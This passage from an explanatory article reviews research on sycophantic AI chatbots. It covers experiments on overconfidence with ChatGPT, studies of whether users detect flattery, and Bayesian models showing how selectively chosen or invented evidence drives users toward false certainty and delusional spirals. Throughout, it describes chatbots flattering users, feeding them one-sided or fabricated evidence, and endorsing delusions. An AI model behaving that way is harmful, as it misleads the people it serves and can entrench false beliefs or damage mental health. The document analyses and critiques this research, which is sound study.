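Rathje and colleagues would have had to test people's skill, and find that self-ratings rose more among the least skilled, to show that flattery strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect. If the ratings had risen more among the most skilled, flattery would have weakened the effect. Landymore may have used the name loosely to mean anything that makes people think too well of themselves, but then the headline adds nothing to the claim about overconfidence.

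Koch argues that the popular idea that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect is too crude, even for research that measures both skill and confidence. The main evidence is an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, which found that the effect became weaker when people used ChatGPT.

### What happens when researchers measure performance

Fernandes and colleagues recruited 274 people in the United States through Prolific and gave them 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. Each problem appeared next to a ChatGPT window, and participants had to send at least one message about it before answering. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved. The researchers excluded 28 people, mostly for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly, and analyzed the results of the other 246. The study later appeared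 in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*.

| | Problems solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI, in an earlier study | 9.45 |
| People using ChatGPT | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.65 |
| ChatGPT users' estimate of their own score | 16.50 |

With ChatGPT's help, people solved about three and a half more problems than the earlier group, but they overestimated their scores by about the same amount. The researchers knew the real scores, so they could call this overestimation without assuming anything about where people started.

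The comparison with an earlier study was a weakness, so Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study of their own, comparing 245 people who used ChatGPT with 207 who didn't. They promised participants a 50 pence bonus for accurate estimates. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that the ChatGPT users still overestimated their scores, so the first result was probably not due to a lack of effort. The people without AI showed the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern.

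The claim that the pattern disappeared with AI needs some care. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated its performance by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, so the weakest performers still made the largest error. But the highest scorers had all solved 16 problems and couldn't overestimate by more than 4. Fernandes and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allowed for this limit. In simplified form, it is:

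perceived skill = (actual skill + bias) / noise

Skill is measured from the middle of the range, so weak performers have negative values. Bias raises everyone's estimate of themselves. Noise above 1 pulls the estimates toward the middle, so weak performers overrate themselves more than strong ones. In the model, noise was 1.78 for people without AI and 1.01 for people with ChatGPT, so the extra error among weak performers was almost absent with ChatGPT. But bias was about twice as large with ChatGPT, at 0.45 rather than 0.23.

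ChatGPT may have produced this result by making people's scores more similar. About 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Their scores then depended largely on ChatGPT's reasoning rather than their own, which reduced the variation in skill that the Dunning-Kruger effect depends on.

The study's most publicized finding was about people who know a lot about AI. In Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researcher Robin Welsch said that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* went further and called AI-literate users the most overconfident.

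The data support a weaker claim. Participants answered a questionnaire about three aspects of AI literacy: technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Only technical understanding was significantly related to overestimation, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution because the correlations were small. The questionnaire also relied on people to describe their own knowledge, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test score too. The result is not a reverse Dunning-Kruger effect, which would require better performers to overrate themselves more, because technical understanding was not significantly related to test scores.

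None of this tested flattery. Fernandes and colleagues compared people who used ChatGPT with people who didn't, and they didn't instruct the chatbot to agree with anyone. The chatbot ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, from almost a year before the update that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering. About three quarters of the messages were copies or near-copies of the test questions, so the chatbot had few opinions to agree with.

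Participants also seem to have overrated ChatGPT more than themselves. They estimated that it would have solved about 17.7 problems alone, four more than it did, although a few impossible answers above 20 probably distorted that average. Their estimate of how many problems they could solve without AI hardly changed, from 11.64 before the test to 11.61 afterwards.

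## Could people tell that the chatbot was biased?

Participants generally did not notice bias in their favor. According to the abstract of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, they viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although Rathje and colleagues had instructed both to be one-sided. Other research suggests that people can notice sycophancy, especially when they read someone else's conversation or deliberately test a chatbot.

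### Bias, enjoyment and choice

Hedrih reports that experiment 1 measured how biased participants thought the chatbot was and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Experiment 2 added a measure of engagement. According to Tech Policy Press, participants had more extreme and certain beliefs "but greater enjoyment" with the sycophantic chatbot. They consistently chose the sycophantic chatbots over the disagreeable ones.

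The public summaries give no figures for any of these results, so it is hard to know how literally to take "unbiased". An average bias rating of either 5 or 35 on a scale from 0 to 100 could fit that description, but a rating of 35 would mean that many participants suspected some bias.

The choice result shows that people prefer agreement to challenge, but not whether they prefer flattery to an even-handed conversation, because the abstract compares the sycophantic chatbots only with the disagreeable ones. Naveed and Fain found that people were less satisfied with a chatbot instructed to put accuracy first, but no more satisfied with sycophantic versions than with the ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer greater sycophancy either. People may therefore choose sycophantic chatbots more to avoid criticism than to get praise.

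### Did flattery make people worse at noticing bias?

In their experiments, Rathje and colleagues measured only how biased people thought their own chatbot was. Their abstract refers to people's "blindness to sycophantic AI", which is easy to misread as a claim that flattery weakens people's ability to notice bias.

To test whether flattery weakens people's general ability to notice bias, researchers could give everyone the same slanted newspaper article after the conversation, perhaps about taxes, and ask how biased it was. If the sycophantic group noticed less slant than the control group, flattery would have weakened that ability. Neither the abstract nor the press coverage mentions such a test. A simpler explanation is that Ana, the invented supporter of gun control, notices bias as well as before, but was never good at noticing bias in her favor.

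If flattery weakened the general ability to spot bias, an hour with a sycophantic chatbot would make Ana more vulnerable to slanted news and advertising. Otherwise, she would be at risk mainly from what the chatbot itself told her.

Recognizing agreement is also different from recognizing bias. Most participants in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* could tell whether a chatbot had agreed with them. Ana might know that the chatbot agreed with her and still conclude that it had judged the evidence fairly.

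### Why agreement can look neutral

Psychologists call people's belief that they see the world as it is "naive realism." According to Pronin (2007), this belief leads people to think that those who see things differently are biased. If Ana thinks the facts plainly favor gun control, a chatbot that agrees with her seems to be reporting the facts.

In a related tendency called the bias blind spot, people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. In surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travelers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate. According to Pronin, the blind spot arises partly because people check themselves for bias by examining their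 own thoughts, and they find nothing because bias often works unconsciously.

Both tendencies are about how people judge themselves and other people, so applying them to chatbots is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, trace the asymmetry to the fact that other people's judgments sometimes differ from one's own. If Ana talks to a disagreeable chatbot, she can conveniently explain the difference between their opinions as bias. A sycophantic chatbot shares her opinion, so she has no difference to explain, and she couldn't suspect its opinion without suspecting her own.

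The hostile media effect is the tendency of people on both sides of a conflict to see the same news coverage as biased against them. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed people television coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre, in which a Lebanese militia killed Palestinian and Lebanese civilians. People speculated widely at the time about whether Israeli forces had allowed the killings. According to *Media Bias Seems Greater When You Care About The Issue*, the viewers were 144 Stanford students, including moderates and students recruited from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli associations.

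Pro-Arab and pro-Israeli viewers each thought that the programs were biased against their side. They judged the fairness of the same facts differently and also disagreed about what the programs contained. The Washington Post reports that pro-Israeli viewers counted 16 positive references to Israel and 57 negative ones. The best-informed partisans were the most likely to see bias against their side. The psychologist Lee Ross said this was because they noticed more of the context that the news had left out.

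The same thing could happen with a chatbot's reply about gun control. Suppose Ana and her neighbor Ben, who opposes gun control, both read this: "Studies link background checks to fewer gun deaths. Some owners worry about self-defense, but these laws still let them keep a gun at home." Ana sees a relevant fact and a fair mention of the other side. Ben sees that the reply mentions his concern only to dismiss it and leaves out studies that found no such link. Ben is right about the omission, but if the reply had favored his side, Ana would probably have been the one to notice what was missing.

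A simple model makes this more precise. Ana's position is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers mean more support for gun control, and Ben's is 30. Suppose each of them measures a reply's slant from their own position instead of from the midpoint:

perceived slant = position of the reply − position of the reader

| Reply | Slant Ana perceives | Slant Ben perceives |
|---|---|---|
| Favors gun control (70) | None | 40 points in favor |
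| Balanced (50) | 20 points against | 20 points in favor |
| Opposes gun control (30) | 40 points against | None |

In a simple model, readers judge a reply's bias by how far it is from their own position. A sycophantic reply looks neutral because it matches the reader's position. A balanced reply looks slanted against readers on both sides, which is the hostile media effect, and a disagreeable reply looks the most slanted. Real people probably correct for their own views to some extent, but the model puts the replies in the same order as the ratings in Rathje and colleagues' study.

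However, the model leaves out what people expect of a source. Newswatch's *Two views of the same news find opposite biases* (2006), a copy of the Washington Post article, notes that the hostile media effect seems to apply only to news sources that try to be balanced. The disagreeable chatbot did not try to be balanced, so the ratings of it are not a direct example of the effect. The default chatbot would be a better test if it tends to present both sides. The model predicts that people would rate it as more biased than the sycophantic chatbot and less biased than the disagreeable one.

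### How much of the rating was a mistake?

Participants who called the disagreeable chatbot biased were partly right, since it would argue against gun control with Ana and for it with Ben. But the sycophantic chatbot also took a side, the participant's own, so it was a mistake to rate it as less biased.

The sycophantic chatbot argued for gun control when the participant supported it, and the disagreeable chatbot argued for it when the participant opposed it, so supporters and opponents rated similar arguments. Suppose supporters rated the bias of these arguments at 20 out of 100 and opponents rated it at 80. If the arguments were the same, the two groups' errors add up to at least 60 points, whatever the true level of bias, so at least one group was wrong by 30 points or more.

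The two chatbots' arguments were probably not identical, though. If the disagreeable chatbot acknowledged good points on both sides while presenting other perspectives, it was less one-sided than the sycophantic chatbot, and the ratings were even less accurate. If it objected to everything, some of its worse rating may have been justified. Researchers could test this by having supporters and opponents rate the same transcripts without knowing which chatbot produced them.

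The word "biased" can also mean different things. A person may call a chatbot biased because it favors a political party or because it treated their own view unfairly. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by asking people whether ChatGPT leaned to the left or the right, and how strongly. With such a question, researchers could compare the lean people perceived with the direction of the chatbot's arguments.

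Almost any chatbot may also look fair next to a disagreeable one. Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one designed to present several perspectives without taking a side. They added a challenging chatbot in two of their five studies. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting, which makes it easier to separate the effects of affirming people from those of challenging them.

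Evidence from personal conflicts suggests that people also miss sycophancy when the alternative chatbot is milder. Powers Health's *Want a bootlicking yes man* (2026) describes a study by the Stanford researcher Myra Cheng and colleagues in which participants trusted sycophantic AI more than non-sycophantic AI but described both as objective.

People also sometimes distrust a chatbot that correctly contradicts them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems with chatbots, describes a participant who was sure that a model was not overfitting, or learning its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The chatbot correctly explained that overfitting was the problem, but the participant still disagreed and rated it as unreliable. Ana can't check what a chatbot says about gun control against a known correct answer, so one that challenges her has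 even less chance of convincing her that it is being fair.

A chatbot can be less persuasive when people think it is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that ChatGPT changed people's minds less after researchers strengthened their impression that it was biased against their party. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, the disagreeable chatbots made people's views more moderate despite seeming highly biased, so they might have had a larger effect if they had seemed fair. The sycophantic chatbots didn't have this disadvantage, which may have made people less likely to question their one-sided facts.

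### When people do notice sycophancy

Many ChatGPT users complain about sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the Reddit community r/ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025 by about 54,000 people. They found the posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, then read through posts and comments and grouped them by theme. Users described four ways of detecting it:

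- They noticed stock praise, such as replies that opened with "Perfect" or "Excellent".
- They used what they already knew. One person proposed weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it supported them all.
- They compared its answers with books, web searches, other chatbots or earlier versions of ChatGPT.
- They asked the same question in different ways and found that the answer changed to suit the wording.

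Stock praise is the easiest sign to spot, but spotting it may not keep people's views from becoming more extreme. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts, not validation, made views more extreme. One Reddit user described skipping the compliments to get to the content. If Ana did this, she would avoid the flattery but still read the one-sided facts. Asking the same question from the opposite side would be more useful, because she cannot tell from a single conversation whether the chatbot would have agreed with Ben too.

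The Reddit study can't show how common this awareness is. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts about sycophancy, so people who had never noticed it were unlikely to appear. They also estimated how often each theme came up by using word lists, a method that can miss unusual phrasing and misclassify jokes. By this rough count, about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concerns about sycophancy, and about 10% was positive about it or related behavior. Only about 0.26% of users worried that it gave people an inflated view of themselves.

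That last figure fits a remark by Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the study of personal conflicts. Powers Health quotes him as saying that users know models flatter them, but don't know that the flattery makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophancy looks to outsiders. They began with 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research. In the first study, 291 people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated how well each statement described the chatbot. The researchers kept the statements that best captured distinct aspects of sycophancy, and eight remained after a second study with another 291 people. A third study, with 295 people and new conversations, largely confirmed the result.

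The eight statements form three groups. The table gives average ratings from the second study, on a scale from 1 to 5, and each group's correlation with trust in the chatbot. "A" is the user.

| | Example statement | Sycophantic chatbot | Challenging chatbot | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | 4.46 | 2.70 | −0.01 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | 3.82 | 2.17 | −0.26 |
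| Excitement | "Was enthusiastic about the conversation" | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.24 |

Participants clearly recognized the sycophantic chatbot. They trusted chatbots less when they saw more flattery and eagerness to please, but uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. The third study found the same pattern. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a chatbot can agree with everything users say without losing their trust, as long as it doesn't seem too flattering or eager to please.

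The scale does not contradict Rathje and colleagues' bias ratings. None of its eight statements is about whether the chatbot was biased, so a person could give the chatbot a high score for agreement and still consider it fair. The comparison was also easy, because one chatbot was instructed to agree or flatter and the other to challenge the user. And the raters were reading other people's conversations. Rehani and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be harder to notice for the person receiving it, because agreement seems appropriate to someone who thinks they are making sense. Having participants and strangers rate the same conversations would test this.

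Studies of people judging their own conversations give weaker signs of awareness. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the vast majority of participants could not distinguish the response styles of two chatbots that differed in sycophancy, although 12 of them described everyday chatbots contradicting themselves to keep agreeing. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people rated how sycophantic a chatbot had been on a scale where 5 was neutral and 9 was strongly sycophantic. At least half chose 5 or higher, which the study interprets as most people noticing sycophancy. But that count includes neutral answers, and the averages for the two versions were slightly below neutral, at 4.6 and 4.4.

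People may be influenced by a chatbot's bias even when they notice it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,800 people, found that warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw a chatbot but did not reduce its effect on their judgments of a personal dispute.

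## How can agreement raise confidence without bringing anyone nearer the truth?

A chatbot can make people surer of a belief by showing them only evidence that fits it. If they treat that evidence as a fair sample, they will grow more confident even if they reason perfectly and everything the chatbot tells them is true. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University worked out this explanation in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and tested it by having people guess a rule about numbers. Their experiment gives clearer evidence that people grow more confident than that they get no nearer the truth.

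### How selected evidence misleads a careful reasoner

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. It compares how likely the evidence would be under each possible explanation, and shifts belief toward the explanation that made it more likely. With two explanations, the calculation is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the first explanation ÷ probability under the second)

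Suppose Ana, the invented gun control supporter, is trying to discover a rule that produces triples of whole numbers from 1 to 20. She considers two possible rules. The broad rule requires all three numbers to be even, which allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 triples. The narrow rule also requires each number to be 2 more than the last, which allows only eight, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. The broad rule is the true one, and Ana starts out 90% sure of it.

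Ana then sees 2-4-6. If each rule produces all its triples equally often, the chance of seeing this one is 1 in 1,000 under the broad rule and 1 in 8 under the narrow rule. This triple is 125 times as likely under the narrow rule, so she multiplies her odds on that rule by 125. She tells a chatbot that she thinks the numbers rise by 2, and it replies with another example, 8-10-12. She multiplies her odds by 125 again.

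| | Odds on the narrow rule | Ana's belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| After 2-4-6 | 125 to 9 | 93% |
| After the chatbot adds 8-10-12 | 15,625 to 9 | 99.9% |
| If the chatbot had added 2-8-14 instead | 0 | 0% |

A single triple such as 2-8-14 would refute Ana's narrow rule, but a chatbot that picks examples to fit her guess will never show her one.

Ana's arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot picked 8-10-12 without regard to her guess. It chose from the eight triples that fit her guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true. The example was therefore equally likely under both rules, so she should have multiplied her odds by 1 and stayed at 93%.

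This explanation doesn't require Ana to want the narrow rule to be true, or to ignore evidence against it. Batista and Griffiths distinguish it from confirmation bias, people's own tendency to look for evidence that supports what they believe. The two can occur together, since a person who asks only for supporting examples makes the chatbot's selection even more one-sided.

### Why the average belief stays put

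Batista and Griffiths compare two ways a chatbot might choose examples. An unbiased chatbot ignores the user's guess and draws examples from the true process. As examples accumulate, the user grows more confident in whichever of her hypotheses predicts them best. If she has thought of the true rule, her confidence in it approaches 100%.

A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples according to how likely they would be if the user's stated hypothesis were true. This distribution is p(d|h\*), where d is an example and h\* is the user's hypothesis.

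In the model, people state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. If 1,000 people have seen 2-4-6 and are each 93.3% sure of the narrow rule, about 933 of them state that rule and 67 state the broad one. With a sycophantic chatbot, the 933 receive a triple that rises by 2 and become 99.9% sure of the narrow rule. The other 67 receive a triple of even numbers, which almost always disproves the narrow rule. With an unbiased chatbot, all 1,000 receive a random even triple, and only about eight get one that rises by 2.

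| | Nearly certain of the narrow rule | Certain of the broad rule, which is true | Average belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot's example | 0 | 0 | 93.3% |
| After a sycophantic example | 933 | 67 | 93.3% |
| After an unbiased example | 8 | 992 | 0.8% |

The sycophantic chatbot has made everybody surer without changing the average. The general proof is short. If p(h) is a person's belief in hypothesis h before the example, then:

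average new belief in h = Σ [p(d|h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)] × p(d) = Σ p(d|h) × p(h) = p(h)

The sum runs over all possible examples. The expression in square brackets is Bayes' rule, where p(d) is how likely the person thought the example was. The second p(d) is how often the chatbot supplies it. The two are equal, and so cancel, because the chatbot bases its examples on hypotheses that people state in proportion to their beliefs. People therefore see each example as often as they expected to, so on average the examples can't change their beliefs.

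The result depends on how people choose which hypothesis to state. If all 1,000 people stated the rule they thought more likely, they would all receive triples that rise by 2, and their average belief in the false rule would climb from 93.3% to 99.9%. If most of them had favored the true rule, the same chatbot would have pushed them toward the truth. People probably tend to state their favorite guess, so a sycophantic chatbot may strengthen whatever opinion is already leading rather than leave the average unchanged.

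### The experiment with number triples

The experiment adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Most people tested triples that fit their first guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers rising by 2". The true rule was only that the numbers increased, so these tests seemed to confirm guesses that were too narrow.

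In Batista and Griffiths' version, the chatbot supplied the triples, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. They recruited 557 people through Prolific to talk with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and participants saw only two more before their final answer. There were five groups, and the chatbot's instructions differed for each.

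| Chatbot | Instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Use a prepared list of random even triples | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Give even triples that break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praise the participant's thinking, with no instructions about choosing triples | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Give even triples that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Run the task, with no instructions about choosing triples | 5.9% |

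Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 points with random triples.

Unlike opinions about gun control, these guesses can be right or wrong, so the experiment can show overconfidence directly. Among people who failed to find the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming one. The first group saw only triples that obeyed the true rule, yet became more confident in wrong guesses.

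The evidence about finding the truth is weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with the confirming chatbot than with the disconfirming one. The share who found it was 5.7 percentage points lower with the confirming chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 14.5 points lower to 2.9 points higher. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that confirming examples make the rule harder to find than disconfirming ones do.

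The large difference is between random triples and everything else. Random triples may have helped more than disconfirming ones because they were more varied. Someone who believes the numbers rise by 2 can respond to 2-8-14 by switching to "even numbers rising by equal steps", which is still too narrow. A random triple such as 14-4-10 rules out every guess that requires the numbers to rise. Of the 1,000 even triples in Ana's example, only 120 rise. Both the confirming and disconfirming chatbots chose their examples in response to the participant's guess, so neither gave a fair sample.

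The fall of 56.8 points with random triples fits the simple model less well. Ana had only two rules in mind, so one random triple would make her almost certain of the true one. Participants had to think of the rules themselves, and about 70% of this group never found the right one. Many seem to have given up a wrong guess without learning the truth or finding a better guess, which is still an improvement on becoming surer of the wrong one.

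The agreeable chatbot's instructions followed those in the study by Rathje and colleagues. Participants it praised found the rule slightly more often than those with the default chatbot, but with roughly 100 people in each group, the difference of about six points could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that enthusiastic praise made the task harder.

Batista and Griffiths also concluded that the confirming and default chatbots had equivalent effects. Their test for equivalence in finding the rule was lenient, because it allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's success rate.

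In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who found the random triples baffling may have been more likely to leave, which would make that group look more successful than it was. But dropout can't plausibly explain the main contrast. Even if another 16% of the random group had stayed and all failed, its success rate would still have been about 25%, more than four times that of the default group.

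A bigger limitation is that the task was abstract and the stakes were low. Participants spent a median of 5.4 minutes on it for $1.10, and changing their minds about even numbers would not lower their friends' opinion of them. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that political beliefs might be harder to shift because people hold them more firmly. They also suggest that the effect could be stronger in politics, where developers train models heavily to avoid giving offense.

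### Do people correct for one-sided evidence?

Ana would have avoided her mistake if she had allowed for the way the chatbot picked its examples. Earlier research suggests many people don't do this, even when they know that something is missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) asked students to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff in each of six legal cases. Some students read only one side's arguments but were reminded repeatedly that the jurors had read both.

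Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who read both sides predicted 11.3. Everyone also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for students who read one side and 11.1 for students who read both, so having less information made people slightly more confident, but not more accurate. Students who read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate than those who read both, and students who read only the defendant's side were about as accurate as those who read both.

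One-sided arguments swayed people most when both sides had persuasive arguments. Political disputes that last for decades are often like this.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke studied a problem closer to sycophancy, in which a source is more likely to share information that resembles what its audience already believes. A substantial fraction of participants based their estimates only on the information they saw, as if it were a fair sample of the information they hadn't seen.

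But one-sided evidence doesn't always strengthen people's initial views. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, an ordinary chatbot gave participants 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, but on average their choices moved away from that leaning. About 38% of the arguments were still on the other side. If participants already knew most of the arguments for their own side, a few new objections could matter more, just as one 2-8-14 outweighs any number of triples like 8-10-12. Batista and Griffiths' model describes a chatbot whose evidence always fits the user's guess, so it may overstate the effect of chatbots whose evidence only usually does.

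### From a hunch to near-certainty

A second model describes the same process over a long conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. After weeks of talking with a chatbot, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Such cases are often called "AI psychosis" or "delusional spiraling", and the paper cites almost 300 that a group called the Human Line Project has documented.

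The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. "Safe" is the true answer. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states one of the two opinions, choosing each as often as her belief in it warrants.
2. The chatbot privately gathers two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
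3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it responds sycophantically, choosing whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The user starts at 50-50 and, in the first version, assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each reported piece of evidence multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she needs odds of 99 to 1, so she has to hear 12 more pieces of evidence for that view than against it (1.5 to the 12th power is about 130). Chandra and colleagues call reaching that level within 100 rounds a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1.

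With an impartial chatbot, the chance of a run of misleading evidence that long is below 1%. With a chatbot that always responds sycophantically and is free to invent evidence, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer, while the rest moved toward the true one. Which way they went depended largely on the opinion they happened to express early on. Even when π was only 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

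The simulations also included a chatbot that made up evidence at random rather than to please the user. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above zero. Random errors tend to cancel out, but sycophantic errors build on one another because a user who leans toward "dangerous" says so more often and then hears more evidence for it.

Preventing the chatbot from lying reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. Suppose a chatbot has two pieces of true evidence about vaccines, each with a 60% chance of pointing to safety, and always reports one that flatters the user if it can. When the user calls vaccines dangerous, the chatbot can support her unless both pieces point to safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. She therefore hears support for the false view 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. When she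 calls vaccines safe, she hears support 84% of the time. The true view still gets support more often, but a user who comes to believe the false one will hear plenty of accurate evidence for it.

### What if the user knows?

Torres eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues therefore modeled an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its evidence but doesn't know how often her chatbot is sycophantic. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot.

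This helped a great deal. The marketing news site PPC Land notes that the chart of spiral rates for informed users only goes up to 1.5%, while the one for uninformed users goes up to 60%. Informed users' rates were still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 they fell, because constant flattery is easy to detect. The informed user then ignored the chatbot and stayed close to 50-50, so she avoided the false belief but learned nothing about vaccines.

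For informed users, a chatbot that told only selected truths was more dangerous than one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths create a weaker statistical pattern than fabrications, which makes the pattern harder for users to notice.

Even perfect reasoners, who judge their own certainty correctly, will be wrong about once in every 100 cases where they are 99% sure. If the informed user's picture of the chatbot is right, probability theory limits her spirals to about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the values of π she considered possible. The simulated rates are in this range. They show that a sycophantic chatbot can increase a small risk, which would matter among a billion users, but not that informed users are likely to be deluded.

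### Objections to the spiral model

Some coverage has overstated the result. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls the paper a formal proof that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", however skeptical the user is at first. The paper reports simulations, and even with the most sycophantic chatbot, half of the simulated users avoided the false belief. Chandra and colleagues also state that users who start out more confident in the truth spiral less often.

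The 50-50 starting point matters for the cases that motivated the model, because few people begin that undecided about whether they live in a false universe. A user who initially gives an idea a 1 in 1,000 chance needs 29 more pieces of evidence for it than against it to become 99% sure, compared with 12 for a user who starts at 50-50. She will also seldom express the idea, so the chatbot will have few opportunities to support it. The model therefore fits an undecided person's questions about vaccines better than it fits the strangest delusions.

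The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* also objects that the model reduces complex beliefs to a question with two answers and can't show how often spirals happen to real people. Chandra and colleagues take π to be roughly 50–70% for leading chatbots, based on a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions. But Batista and Griffiths note that in the same study, chatbots switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The right value of π for a conversation about vaccines or politics could be quite different.

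Chandra and colleagues defend their idealized user by arguing that a perfect reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people can resist, so if she is vulnerable, ordinary people should be too. The argument has some force, but the uninformed user calculates perfectly while wrongly assuming that the chatbot is impartial. Perfect reasoning can also make someone easier to mislead. The simulated user responds fully to every piece of evidence and hears from nobody except the chatbot. Someone who barely listens to it, or who has a sensible friend, may learn less from a good chatbot but be safer with a bad one.

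Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, built a model that allows for some of this resistance. In its simplest form, belief changes at the rate

aH − r(e^H − e^−H)

where H measures how far a person leans toward the false view (positive) or the true one (negative). The number a is the strength of the chatbot's echo multiplied by the person's love of flattery, and r is the person's tendency to drift back to the middle. A slight leaning fades if a is less than 2r and grows if a is greater. With r at 0.5, an echo of 1.2 has no lasting effect on someone whose love of flattery is 0.5, because 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 is below the threshold of 1. It traps someone whose love of flattery is 1.2, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

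In this model a little sycophancy can be harmless, whereas even a small amount increased the risk in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, partly because their simulated users never drift back. Ghosh and colleagues also find that strong enough outside evidence can reverse a false belief. They did not estimate their numbers from real conversations, so we can't use the model to locate the threshold for actual people.

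Records of real conversations offer some support for a feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzed chat logs in which 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fit the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. But the logs contained many delusional conversations by design, so they can't show how common such conversations are. A chatbot can also influence a user in ways other than selecting evidence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. The models by Batista and Griffiths and by Chandra and colleagues don't include this kind of praise.

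### What the models explain about political views

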